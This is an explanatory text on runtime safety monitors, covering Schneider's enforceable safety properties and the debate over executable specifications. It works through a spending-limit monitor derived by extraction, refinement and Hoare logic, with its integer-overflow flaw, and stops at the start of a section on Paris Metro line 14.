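# Executable specifications and verified implementations for runtime safety monitors

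## Runtime monitors and what it means to trust one

A runtime monitor is a program that observes the events of a running system and decides whether each event, or sequence of events, follows the system's rules. Firewalls are runtime monitors, and so is the part of an operating system that checks each request to open a file. A guardrail is a monitor that can block the outputs or actions of a learned model, such as a language model that can send e-mail or make purchases. Monitors are attractive in all these settings for much the same reason, which is that they are small and have few rules, while the systems they monitor may be too large or too obscure for anyone to check completely.

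For example, one rule for a lift is that the motor must not start while the door is open. The monitor receives three kinds of event (door opens, door closes, motor starts) and needs to store only whether the door is currently open. A trace is the recorded sequence of events that a monitor checks. In the trace "door opens, door closes, motor starts, door opens, motor starts", the first motor start follows the rule and the second breaks it.

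How a monitor is wired determines whether it can only report a violation or also prevent it. A reporting monitor writes the violation to a log or sounds an alarm, but the lift still moves off with its door open. A preventing monitor sits between the controller and the motor and withholds the start signal. Prevention is harder because the monitor must receive each event before it takes effect, have control of the motor, and respond in time. Errors in a preventing monitor are also more disruptive. A faulty door sensor would take the lift out of service, whereas with a reporting monitor it would only send a mechanic to investigate a false alarm.

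A monitor is unnecessary if someone can prove in advance that the system never breaks the rule, as Schneider notes in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Such a proof needs a specification, a statement in a formal language of what the program must do, and most large software doesn't have one. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an undated article from the formal verification company Galois, points out that nobody has a specification for the Chrome browser, a word processor or even the PDF format. A monitor needs a formal statement of only its own rules, which is much less to write.

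### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor. Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out the limits of monitors that see each step a program (the target) is about to take and can intervene only by halting the target before that step. These monitors cannot see the target's source code or predict its later behaviour.

The rule must therefore meet three conditions. Such a monitor observes only one run of the program, so the rule must judge each run independently of the program's other possible runs. The monitor cannot observe future events, so a trace that already breaks the rule must still break it however the run continues. Otherwise, the monitor would have to allow a bad trace that later events could repair, and the program might stop before those events occurred. Finally, the monitor has to act at a specific point in the run,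 so every run that breaks the rule must do so after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet these demands are safety properties: every violation shows up in some finite trace, and no later event can undo it. In symbols, let $\Gamma$ be the set of runs that the rule allows, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if and only if, for every run $\sigma$,

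$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma .$$

That is, each forbidden run has a point $i$ after which no continuation $\tau$ leads back into the allowed set. Schneider showed that a monitor limited to stopping its target can enforce only safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) reduce this to two conditions: the sequence of actions determines whether a run complies, and nothing bad happens on any prefix of a compliant run.

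Access control passes the test because its forbidden traces are those that end with someone attempting an operation without the right to perform it. A rule that nobody should wait forever for a printer fails because the printer may still come free after any finite wait, so no finite trace can show that the rule has been broken. Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. Whether a public value $y$ reveals a secret $x$ depends on what $y$ would have been in other runs with a different $x$, and the monitor observes only the run that took place. Schneider gives an example from commerce of a requirement that a monitor can only partly enforce. Once a customer has paid, the monitor can forbid the seller's program to take any step other than delivery, but it cannot make the program deliver, since the program may just stop, and a trace that ends there contains no forbidden step.

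The converse is false, because halting a program cannot enforce every safety property. One example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A finite trace can show a violation, but halting the program does not stop the clock, so the wait still exceeds the limit. Halting does work if the limit is counted in the program's own steps. Later theory handles such cases by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. A monitor that can suppress a program's actions, or insert actions of its own, can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, it might hold back a payment until the goods have gone out.

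Schneider also gives a design for monitors of enforceable rules, the security automaton, which consists of a set of states and the steps each state permits. Two states are enough to forbid sending messages after reading a file. In the state "no file read", the program may do anything, and reading a file moves the automaton to the state "file read", where the program may do anything except send. When the program attempts a step that the current state does not permit, the monitor halts it. Some safety properties need memory that keeps growing as the program runs, such as Schneider's example of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, but he saw no sign that the policies of real systems do.

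### Sound and permissive

A monitor is sound if it lets no violation through, and permissive if it does not block what the rules allow. A monitor that only reports violations fails in the corresponding ways when it misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Schneider observes that ruling out further runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one. Even a monitor that permits no runs is sound. For example, a monitor that never lets a lift move also prevents it from moving with its door open. A theorem that establishes only soundness therefore holds for some useless monitors, and anyone who reads "we proved the monitor correct" should check whether the proof also shows that the monitor permits runs that satisfy the property.

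Designers sometimes give up permissiveness on purpose. No monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce an information-flow rule exactly, so monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter safety property instead. One such property is the ban on sending after reading. It stops a program from mailing out the contents of a private file, but also from confirming a lunch date after opening a recipe. The monitor is perfectly permissive with respect to the rule in the automaton, but that rule forbids many harmless messages that it was not meant to prevent.

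### Validation and verification

Validation looks for that gap between rule and purpose by checking whether the specification expresses what people meant. Verification checks whether the code does what the specification requires, and either check can succeed while the other fails.

For example, suppose the specification for a program that sorts an array requires only that each element be no greater than the next. A lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a program that meets this requirement by overwriting the array with the numbers 1 to $n$. A proof that this program satisfies its specification would be valid, even though the program destroys the user's data. To rule this out, the specification must also require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements, possibly in another order. Even then, the specification leaves open the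 order of records with equal keys, so someone who wants them to stay in their original order has to specify that too.

Problems with a monitor's rule often lie in how its events are defined. Schneider warns that the automaton that forbids sending after reading matches the intended policy only if every way of sending a message counts as a Send, and a system may have many ways, some of them deep in its internals. Someone who knows the system has to find any that were missed, because a proof about the automaton cannot reveal them.

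Verification compares two formal objects, so a machine can check it. Validation is checking whether a formal object matches an intention, and Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, agrees with the computer scientist Tony Hoare that no formal method can do this, even in principle. Validation therefore relies on inspecting the specification, reasoning about its consequences, and running it on examples.

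### Two routes, and what each leaves to trust

One way to get code that meets its specification is to derive the code through steps that preserve meaning, starting from the specification or from a proof that a suitable program exists. Program extraction generates code automatically from proofs, or from definitions proved correct, in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. Refinement works in stages, replacing each version of the program with a more concrete one that preserves the guaranteed properties of the previous version. If each step is valid, the finished program needs no separate proof. Trusting the program still requires trusting the specification, the software that checked the steps, and the tool that turned the last formal version into runnable code.

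The other route starts from code. A programmer, or possibly a language model, writes the monitor in an ordinary programming language, and someone then proves that it meets the specification or tests it against the specification on many inputs. The code can be as fast and idiomatic as its writer likes, and the method also works on existing programs. The proof depends on a mathematical model of the programming language, which must match what the compiler does. It also depends on the verification tool, often an SMT solver, which automatically decides whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. Testing relies less on such tools, but it provides evidence only for the inputs tested.

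The trusted base is everything that must be assumed correct for a guarantee to hold. By either route, it includes the specification, the hardware and usually the compiler. It also includes three assumptions that Schneider spells out about the connection between monitor and target: that the monitor can stop the target, that it receives every relevant event, and that the target cannot tamper with it. Even a correct monitor cannot enforce the specification on traffic that bypasses it through an unguarded network port.

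The trusted base also includes people. A textbook chapter, *The Use of Formal Methods*, describes a hypothetical company that has an engineer and an intern check its specification. Even after the check, the requirements may have missed a critical situation, the intern may have misused the proof tool and wrongly believed that a check had passed, or the company may have changed the design before building the product. For reasons like these, Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers the idea that software may be "possibly perfect", with some probability that it is not. On that view, verification gives grounds for assigning the monitor a low probability of imperfection, and how low depends on the trusted base.

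### Should a specification run?

An executable specification can itself be run on inputs, which is useful because running examples is among the few ways to validate a specification. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, argued against requiring specifications to be executable, and Fuchs, in a reply three years later, condensed their case into four objections. First, a language in which everything must run can express less, and leads its users to write algorithms where they should state properties. Second, running a specification checks only individual cases, whereas a proof covers all of them. Third, an executable specification biases the implementation, because programmers copy its structure and because it may fix one result where several would be acceptable. Fourth, it is easier to verify code against a more abstract specification.

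Sorting is one of Hayes and Jones's own examples. They specify it by its result: the output $Y$ is a permutation of the input $X$, and $Y$ is in order. Nothing in this tells anyone how to sort. Fuchs's reply was to write it almost unchanged in a logic language, a kind of programming language in which a program consists of logical statements and the computer searches for values that make them true:

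$$\mathit{sort}(X,Y) \leftarrow \mathit{permutation}(X,Y) \wedge \mathit{ordered}(Y)$$

Fuchs also requires $X$ to be a sequence of natural numbers. To run the specification, the computer generates permutations of the input and tests each one until it finds one that is in order. Fuchs did not have to choose a sorting algorithm, and the text still reads as a statement of properties, so the first objection looks weak for this example.

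Running the sorting specification by generating and testing whole permutations is very slow. Ten numbers have 3,628,800 permutations, and twenty have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, which would take a machine testing a billion a second about 77 years. Fuchs shows that a language can run the same specification faster if it tests the first two elements before generating the third, and abandons any start that is out of order. For twenty distinct numbers, the search then extends only the starts that are in order, of which there are about a million. This is still impractical for sorting, but it is fast enough for trying out examples, which is all Fuchs intends it for.

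The bias objection is clearest when two records have the same key. If the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) are sorted by number, both (1, a), (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a), (2, c), (2, b) are correct results. If the specification were a procedure such as insertion sort, it would produce only the first, because insertion sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order. A quicksort that returned the second would then violate the specification, even though no user had asked for either order. Northeastern University's course notes *Implementations as Formal Specifications* make the general point that when an implementation serves as the specification, its accidental features become as mandatory as its essential ones. Fuchs avoids this problem because his version, with "less than" relaxed to "less than or equal", returns both lists, but that depends on his choice of language. In a functional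 language, where a function returns one value for each input, the same specification would have to return the set of all acceptable lists or check whether a proposed list is acceptable.

A one-line proof from the permutation clause shows that the output is always as long as the input. Running the specification confirms this only for the lists that someone tried. Fuchs accepts this limitation, but replies that each run in a logic language is itself a small proof, and that when there are finitely many answers, the computer can list them all and thereby show that there are no more. He is right, and this makes the test on the three records more informative than an ordinary test, but the proof still covers only those three records.

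Fuchs fully concedes the last objection, that executability contributes little to verifying an implementation. Sorting is an example. Verifying quicksort against a description of the result means proving that it permutes its input and leaves it in order, whereas verifying it against insertion sort means proving that two quite different algorithms agree, which is false for records with equal keys. Fuchs prefers to avoid the problem by transforming the executable specification into an efficient program through steps that preserve its meaning, which is again derivation.

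A language loses some expressive power if everything in it must run. Fuchs translated most of Hayes and Jones's examples, but several needed extra information. Hayes and Jones define the greatest common divisor as a common divisor such that no natural number is a larger one. A computer cannot search all the natural numbers, so Fuchs added that a divisor of a number is never larger than the number. Hayes and Jones doubted that such a bound would always be easy to find. Fuchs agreed and suggested an educated guess, which is risky in a specification because a guess that is too low gives wrong answers. He declined to translate one example, which defines an approximate square root $r_1$ of $x$ by the existence of a real number $r$ with $r^2 = x$ and $|r_1 - r| < 0.01$. He objected that this definition gives no method for finding $r_1$ and cannot even be used to test a candidate. The second objection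 goes too far, because for $r_1$ of at least 0.01 the condition is equivalent to $(r_1 - 0.01)^2 < x < (r_1 + 0.01)^2$, which a computer can check. But deriving that inequality takes algebra, which supports Hayes and Jones's point that making a specification run requires reasoning the specification itself does not need. Fuchs's conclusion is narrower than his title. He concludes that specifications can be made to run at nearly the same level of abstraction if they are already constructive, meaning that they show how to find what they describe.

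Most later writers took a position between the two. Gravell and Henderson (1996) reviewed the arguments, used execution to validate the published specification of a commercial software package, and concluded that execution can be highly valuable as a supplement to inspection and proof. The conference paper *agile specifications* (2009) suggested that two decades of progress might have made it possible to run declarative specifications that Hayes and Jones had thought infeasible to run.

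Monitors are an easier case than sorting programs. A monitor's specification determines whether a trace satisfies the rule, so each trace has one right answer and the problem with equal keys does not arise. Much of the lost expressive power would also have been useless, since a monitor of Schneider's kind could not enforce a rule that no finite trace can violate. Schneider requires the conditions in a security automaton to be computable, and he notes that such a policy can be tested or prototyped by running the automaton. An executable specification can still favour a particular implementation. The simplest one stores the whole trace and rereads it at every event, which is easy to validate but soon becomes too slow to use. A practical monitor stores a few numbers instead, and somebody has to show that it gives the same answers.

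## One spending-limit monitor built by three routes

A monitor for a spending limit decides whether each payment that a program requests fits within a budget. It does not need to keep the whole trace of payments, because one number, the total $s$ approved so far, is enough. When a request for an amount $a$ arrives, the monitor compares $s + a$ with the cap $C$. Its decision $d$ (true to approve, false to refuse) and the new total $s'$ must satisfy

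$$d = (s + a \le C), \qquad s' = \begin{cases} s + a & \text{if } d \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the cap is 5,000 and three requests arrive for 2,000 each, the monitor approves the first two, which brings the total to 4,000. The third would bring it to 6,000, so the monitor refuses it and the total stays at 4,000. The monitor would still approve a later request for 1,000.

Each equation shows how to compute its left-hand side, so the specification is executable. It is also so close to a program that any difficulty in turning it into one comes from the route rather than the rule.

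### Why "the total never exceeds the cap" is not enough

Most people would probably say that this monitor must keep the total from exceeding the cap. As a specification, this means that if $s \le C$ before a request, then $s \le C$ after it. A monitor that refuses every payment meets this requirement, since its total stays at zero. So does a monitor that approves every payment and never updates $s$, because the requirement constrains only the stored number, not the money that leaves the account. A monitor could also meet it by raising $C$ whenever a payment would push $s$ above it.

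Apt and Olderog (2019) discuss the same problem for addition in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*. A program can meet the requirement that $z = x + y$ at the end without adding $x$ and $y$, by setting all three variables to zero. To prevent this, they record the initial values of $x$ and $y$ in extra variables that the program cannot touch, and require that $z$ equal the sum of those values. The monitor's equations similarly keep the old total $s$ apart from the new total $s'$.

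For each $s$ and $a$, the equations allow exactly one decision and one new total, which rules out the monitor that refuses everything. They also imply the rule about the cap. A total that starts at zero never exceeds a non-negative cap, because an approval gives $s' = s + a \le C$ and a refusal leaves the total unchanged.

Negative amounts need a separate decision. A request for −3,000 would pass the test when $s$ is 4,000 and lower the total to 1,000, leaving room for 4,000 of new spending. This may be right if negative amounts are refunds, but a requesting program that can invent them could use them to get around the limit. The formula doesn't specify whether to allow them, so someone has to ask the people who wanted the limit. In what follows, amounts are zero or more.

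### Proofs as programs

In ordinary mathematics, people can prove that something exists without giving a way to find it. Constructive logic does not accept such proofs. A constructive proof that some number has a property must show how to obtain the number, so it contains a method for computing it.

The correspondence between proofs and programs makes this precise. The article *Propositions as Types* credits the logician Haskell Curry with noticing part of it in 1934, and William Howard with working it out in notes that circulated from 1969 but were not published until 1980. Each logical statement corresponds to a type (a kind of data), and each proof of the statement corresponds to a program of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of each. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, labeled to show which. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any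 proof of A into a proof of B.

The monitor also needs "for every" and "there exists". A proof that something holds for every $x$ is a function that takes any $x$ and returns a proof for that $x$. For existence, Howard (1969) suggested in *The formulae-as-types notion of construction* a pair containing a value and a proof that the value has the required property. Suppose we have a proof that for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that $\alpha(x,y)$ holds. Running the proof on $x$ and keeping only the value gives a function $\varphi$ such that $\alpha(x,\varphi(x))$ holds for every $x$, so the proof contains a program that meets the specification $\alpha$.

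For the monitor, let $\mathit{Step}(s,a,d,s')$ stand for the two equations, and let the amounts be natural numbers, which excludes negative requests. The theorem is

$$\forall s\,\forall a.\;\; s \le C \;\rightarrow\; \exists d\,\exists s'.\;\; \mathit{Step}(s,a,d,s') \wedge s' \le C .$$

To prove it, take any $s$ and $a$ with $s \le C$. Either $s + a \le C$ or $s + a > C$.

- If $s + a \le C$, choose $d = \text{true}$ and $s' = s + a$. Both equations hold, and $s' \le C$ is the condition of this case.
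- If $s + a > C$, choose $d = \text{false}$ and $s' = s$. Both equations hold again, and $s' \le C$ is the assumption from the start.

To read the proof as a program, turn "take any $s$ and $a$" into two parameters, the division into cases into a conditional, and the chosen values into results:

$$\mathit{decide}(s,a) = \textbf{if } s + a \le C \textbf{ then } (\text{true},\, s + a) \textbf{ else } (\text{false},\, s)$$

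The proof uses the step "either $s + a \le C$ or $s + a > C$". Classical logic justifies it by the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. Constructive logic does not accept that law in general, because the law does not determine which is the case. A constructive proof must therefore include a method for comparing two natural numbers, and this method becomes the comparison routine of the finished program. If the method is to subtract one from both numbers until either reaches zero, the program takes 5,000 rounds to compare 6,000 with 5,000. If the proof works through the binary digits instead, the program needs about thirteen. Both proofs establish the same theorem, but the choice between them can determine whether the monitor is fast enough to use.

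Suppose the rule instead allowed a payment only if a given program would eventually stop. In classical logic, every request has a correct decision. But no program can compute that decision in all cases, because doing so would solve the halting problem, so there is no constructive proof that every request has one.

The method doesn't protect against a weak specification. If the theorem required only $s' \le C$, its shortest proof would set $d = \text{false}$ and $s' = s$ for every request, and the program in that proof would refuse every request.

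### Extracting code, and writing the function first

Program extraction automates this reading of the proof. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces extraction in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to Christine Paulin-Mohring's 1989 work. Pierre Letouzey later built a less restricted version that produces code in the functional languages OCaml, Haskell and Scheme. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) explains that the extractor replaces types and logical statements, which do not contribute to computation, with a placeholder. In $\mathit{decide}$, it removes the evidence that $s \le C$ and that $s' \le C$, leaving a function that takes two numbers and returns a true-or-false value and a new total.

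Removing the evidence makes the program smaller, but it also removes a check on the caller. In Rocq, a caller must prove that $s \le C$ to apply the theorem, whereas the extracted OCaml function accepts any total. If someone restores a damaged record in which $s$ is 9,000, the function rejects the next payment and returns 9,000 as the new total, which is above the cap.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) gives examples of this kind. A type in Rocq may require each number to come with a proof that it is within bounds. Extraction keeps only the number, so a user can substitute an out-of-bounds OCaml constant and lead the program into cases that the proof had ruled out. In another example, Rocq proves that a function always returns true, but the running OCaml code returns false. In both examples, a person connected the extracted code to outside code that broke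 an assumption, so the extractor is not at fault.

Most projects do not start from an existence proof. They write the function in the proof assistant, prove it correct, and then generate code from it. CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, is an example. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes how its verified parts were programmed directly in Coq, in a plain functional style, before extraction. For the spending limit, the author would write $\mathit{decide}$ as above and then prove

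$$\forall s\,\forall a.\;\; s \le C \;\rightarrow\; \mathit{Step}(s,a,\mathit{decide}(s,a)) .$$

The proof covers the same two cases, but none of it ends up in the program. The author can choose a fast comparison routine, leave the proof to an automatic tool, and shorten the proof later without changing how the monitor runs.

The plain style also helps extracted code pass OCaml's type checker. Rocq's type system is more expressive than OCaml's, so some extracted programs fail the check, and the extractor has to insert instructions that turn it off locally. CompCert needs no such instructions. Its developers still got some awkward output when Rocq expanded a definition with one special case and one default into 25 cases, and extraction then produced 24 copies of the code for the default.

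### Deriving the code by refinement

The refinement calculus also produces code that needs no separate proof, but it does so by changing a specification in small steps until a computer can run it. Marsh (1999), in *Program Refinement using a Universal Law*, credits it to Ralph Back, Joe Morris and Carroll Morgan, who published their versions between 1978 and 1988. In all of them, specifications and programs belong to a single language, so a half-finished development is a program in which some parts are executable and others state only what they must achieve.

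The parts that are not yet executable are specification statements. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, write them as

$$w : [\,\mathit{pre},\ \mathit{post}\,],$$

which means: if the initial state satisfies $\mathit{pre}$, change only the variables in $w$ and finish in a state that satisfies $\mathit{post}$. A subscript zero marks the value that a variable had at the start. The specification statement for the monitor is

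$$d, s : [\; 0 \le s \le C \wedge a \ge 0,\;\;\; d = (s_0 + a \le C) \,\wedge\, s = (\textbf{if } d \textbf{ then } s_0 + a \textbf{ else } s_0) \;].$$

Because only $d$ and $s$ appear before the colon, the program may not change $a$ or $C$, so it cannot meet the specification by raising the cap. We call the precondition $I$ and the postcondition $Q$.

The notation $P \sqsubseteq P'$ means that $P'$ refines $P$: every specification that $P$ satisfies, $P'$ satisfies too. Two laws are enough to derive the monitor. The law for conditionals lets the programmer introduce any test $B$:

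$$w : [\mathit{pre}, \mathit{post}] \;\sqsubseteq\; \textbf{if } B \textbf{ then } w : [\mathit{pre} \wedge B,\ \mathit{post}] \textbf{ else } w : [\mathit{pre} \wedge \neg B,\ \mathit{post}]$$

The law for assignments replaces a specification with executable code, subject to a condition:

$$w : [\mathit{pre}, \mathit{post}] \;\sqsubseteq\; w := E \qquad \text{provided that } \mathit{pre} \Rightarrow \mathit{post}[w \backslash E][v_0 \backslash v]$$

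Checking the condition means taking the postcondition, replacing each assigned variable with its new value, and then replacing each initial value with the current variable. The precondition must imply the result.

The derivation has three steps.

1. Apply the law for conditionals with the test $s + a \le C$. This gives

$$\textbf{if } s + a \le C \textbf{ then } d, s : [I \wedge s + a \le C,\ Q] \textbf{ else } d, s : [I \wedge s + a > C,\ Q].$$

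2. Replace the first specification with the assignment $d, s := \text{true},\, s + a$. After the substitutions, $Q$ becomes $\text{true} = (s + a \le C) \wedge s + a = s + a$, which follows from the test.

3. Replace the other specification with $d := \text{false}$. Now $Q$ becomes $\text{false} = (s + a \le C) \wedge s = s$, which follows from the failure of the test.

The result is

$$\textbf{if } s + a \le C \textbf{ then } d, s := \text{true},\, s + a \textbf{ else } d := \text{false}.$$

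Steps 2 and 3 each change only one branch. This is legitimate because, by a theorem of Morgan's, refining a fragment of a program refines the whole program.

The laws leave the design to the programmer, who may choose badly. For example, someone might decide at the outset that the last step will be $d := \text{true}$. A law for final assignments allows this and leaves the following specification for the earlier steps:

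$$d, s : [\, I,\;\; s_0 + a \le C \,\wedge\, s = s_0 + a \,]$$

When the total is 4,000 and the request is for 2,000, no change to $d$ and $s$ can make 6,000 less than or equal to 5,000. Morgan uses the term "miracle" for a specification that no program can satisfy. Morgan and colleagues keep miracles in the calculus because miracles simplify derivations. They compare them with negative numbers, which stand for subtractions that have no answer among the counting numbers. Only another miracle can refine a miracle, so the derivation cannot reach executable code. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge describe such dead ends as safe because a programmer who follows the laws may get stuck or write something inefficient, but will not produce an incorrect program.

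All this depends on the laws being sound. Morgan proved his from a mathematical definition of what each kind of statement does, and later work moved such proofs into proof assistants. *Unifying Semantic Foundations for Automated Verification Tools in Isabelle/UTP* (2019) derives many of the laws as theorems in Isabelle. Its versions guarantee a correct result if the program finishes, but not that it finishes. This gap matters little for the monitor's decision, which has no loop.

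The laws are also very fine-grained. Morgan compares using only the basic laws to calculating derivatives from first principles, and expects programmers to collect more powerful laws as they gain experience. There is little evidence on whether programmers benefit. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (2022) reports a user study of CorC, a tool for developing programs in such steps. The participants said that building a program incrementally helps track down errors, but there were only five, and all had used CorC before.

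### Proving code that already exists

Hoare logic can start from a program that someone has already written. Suppose a programmer has produced this Java method, with the total and the cap stored in the variables `s` and `C`:

```java
boolean request(int a) {
    if (s + a <= C) {
        s = s + a;
        return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

The idea of checking a program through statements attached to it goes back at least to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing, who proposed that programmers supply assertions that someone else could check one at a time. Robert Floyd turned this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and two years later Tony Hoare gave rules for program text.

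Hoare's basic notation, in its modern form, is $\{P\}\;S\;\{Q\}$. It means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the program $S$ runs, and $S$ finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ is true afterwards. His axiom for assignment is

$$\{Q[x := e]\}\;\; x := e \;\;\{Q\}.$$

It works backwards from the condition that should be true after the assignment, replacing $x$ with $e$ to get the condition that must be true before it. For the monitor, $s \le C$ should be true after $s := s + a$, so $s + a \le C$ must be true before it. The Java method tests this condition, and a programmer who did not know which test to write could have calculated it. Edsger Dijkstra based a method for developing programs together with their proofs on such calculations, and the refinement calculus later extended that method.

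The rule for conditionals requires a proof for each branch, one assuming that the test succeeded and the other that it failed. The precondition for the monitor is $0 \le s \le C$ and $a \ge 0$. The postcondition is that the two equations from the specification hold, with $d$ as the returned value, and that $0 \le s \le C$ still holds.

The condition $0 \le s \le C$ is an invariant. Each request finds it true and leaves it true, so it holds however many requests arrive. Finding the right invariant is often the hard part of a Hoare-logic proof, but here it is just the range in which the total is supposed to stay. Three conditions remain to be checked:

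$$\begin{aligned}
\text{at the start:}\quad & 0 \le 0 \le C \\
\text{on approval:}\quad & 0 \le s \le C \,\wedge\, a \ge 0 \,\wedge\, s + a \le C \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le s + a \le C \\
\text{on refusal:}\quad & 0 \le s \le C \,\wedge\, a \ge 0 \,\wedge\, s + a > C \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le s \le C
\end{aligned}$$

The first requires the cap to be non-negative, and the other two are simple arithmetic, which an SMT solver can prove at once. The equations for $d$ and $s$ give the same conditions as steps 2 and 3 of the refinement. *Principles for Verification Tools* (2014) explains this close agreement by proving each refinement law from the Hoare rule for the same kind of statement.

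### When the integers wrap

All three conditions are true, yet the Java method is wrong. The conditions are about mathematical integers, which have no maximum. A 32-bit Java `int` ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum above this range wraps round to the bottom, which is equivalent to subtracting $2^{32}$.

Suppose the total is 4,000 and a request arrives for 2,147,483,647. The true sum is 2,147,487,647, but the computer gets

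$$2{,}147{,}487{,}647 - 4{,}294{,}967{,}296 = -2{,}147{,}479{,}649 .$$

This is less than 5,000, so the monitor approves the payment and stores the negative number as the new total. A second request for the same amount brings the stored total to 3,998. The monitor has now approved two payments of more than two billion each, and the stored total has gone down by 2.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the error. No amount triggers it while the total is zero. When the total is 4,000, only the 4,000 largest amounts trigger it, so a non-negative amount picked at random has about a 1 in 537,000 chance of exposing it.

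The same error appeared in many versions of binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. These versions compute the middle position as `(low + high) / 2`, which fails when `low + high` exceeds the largest `int`, as can happen in lists of about a billion elements or more. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) recounts how Jon Bentley proved such a version correct and tested it for *Programming Pearls*. The error went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch himself had written it into Java's standard library, where it lasted about nine years before it broke someone's program.

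Bloch's first repair was to subtract before adding: `low + ((high - low) / 2)`. The spending limit needs a similar change, from $s + a \le C$ to

$$a \le C - s .$$

The two tests are equivalent for mathematical integers. With 32-bit integers, the new test is safe if $0 \le s \le C$ and $a \ge 0$. Then $C - s$ lies between 0 and $C$, so the subtraction cannot wrap. If the test succeeds, $s + a$ is at most $C$, so the addition that updates the total cannot wrap either. When $s$ is 4,000, the monitor compares 2,147,483,647 with 1,000 and refuses.

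The repair works only if the invariant holds. If the total had already become −2,147,479,649, $C - s$ would overflow to a negative number, and the monitor would refuse every payment from then on.

It also relies on $a \ge 0$, which so far is only a precondition. A request for −5,000 passes the new test when the total is 4,000, and makes the total −1,000. In most programs, it is reasonable to make the caller responsible for a precondition. Here the caller is the program that the monitor is supposed to control, so the monitor should check the sign itself:

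```java
if (a >= 0 && a <= C - s)
```

The specification then has to require that the monitor refuse negative amounts. With this change the Hoare-logic proof needs no assumption about $a$.

A proof can expose the overflow if it uses machine arithmetic. One way is to require that the result of every addition and subtraction lie within the 32-bit range. The original method then fails verification at $s + a$, and the repaired one passes. SBV, a library that checks Haskell programs with an SMT solver, includes the faulty binary search among its examples. When the example models the positions as 32-bit integers, SBV reports the overflow automatically.

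### What each route caught, assumed and left to the compiler

Suppose a programmer writes the test as $a \le C$, which compares each payment with the cap but omits the total. This test approves a request for 2,000 when the total is already 4,000, so all three routes detect the mistake. In a constructive proof, the programmer cannot finish the case in which the test succeeds. In a refinement, the law for assignments does not apply, so the programmer finds the mistake before the code is complete. In a Hoare-logic proof of existing code, the condition for approval fails, but by then the monitor may have been running for months.

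Neither derivation would have revealed the overflow, since both used mathematical integers. The extracted program may still overflow, depending on how it represents numbers. Rocq's basic natural numbers have no upper limit, but their simplest representation is unary, which makes arithmetic slow. The extractor lets users replace a Rocq type with an OCaml one, but OCaml's built-in integers wrap beyond about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ on a 64-bit machine. That is more than anyone could spend, but a malicious program could still request it.

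A programmer who copies the last line of a refinement into Java gets the faulty method above. The calculus can prevent this through data refinement, which replaces one representation of data with another. A step from mathematical integers to 32-bit ones would require a proof that $s + a$ fits in the range, but the programmer can copy the code without taking that step. A Hoare-logic proof has an advantage here because it is about the Java code itself, and a verification tool designed for Java can use Java's arithmetic.

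Each route leaves a different piece of software unproved. Extraction relies on the extractor and the OCaml compiler. *QED at Large* notes that OCaml and Haskell have no complete machine-checked definition of their meaning, which makes it hard even to state what a correct extractor must do. Projects such as MetaCoq and CertiCoq have proved versions of extraction correct in Coq. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) adds verified optimisations and produces code in several languages related to OCaml. At the time, it did not support OCaml itself and performed fewer optimisations than the standard extractor.

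A refinement on paper relies on a person to check the conditions and translate the result into a real language, and then on that language's compiler. A Hoare-logic proof avoids the translation but depends on the verification tool and on how that tool models the language. A proof that assumes that signed integers wrap on overflow is right for Java but not for C, where signed overflow is undefined. Bloch had to correct his own advice for C and C++ two years later because of this. The repaired monitor works in both languages because its arithmetic never overflows.

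All three versions also assume that the monitor finishes one request before it starts the next, so concurrent requests could still exceed the cap.

Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one must also test it. Tests cover few inputs, but they run the finished program, so they exercise the extractor, the compiler and the machine's arithmetic together, all of which the proofs assumed to be correct. A single test of the original method, with a total of 4,000 and the largest possible amount, would have exposed the overflow.

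## Paris Metro line 14: train protection refined from a specification

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with trains that could run without drivers. In its control system, known as Météor, the software that prevents collisions is a runtime monitor. It tracks the trains' positions and speeds and applies the emergency brake when a train is about to break the rules. The manufacturer, Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens), derived this software by refinement, using the B method.

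RATP, the public company that runs the Metro, asked for the B method because of earlier trouble with SACEM, the train control software on the suburban line RER A. Bonvoisin (2016) recounts in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that SACEM had completed its validation when tests on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts including Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of B, then rewrote the specification formally and proved the program against it by hand. Pelhate (2001) reports in *B* that they found about twenty errors in design and code, and that the system entered service a year late. In 1993 RATP began funding Atelier B, an industrial set of tools for B, and in 1995 it required Matra to use the method for Météor's train protection.

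### When the software stops a train

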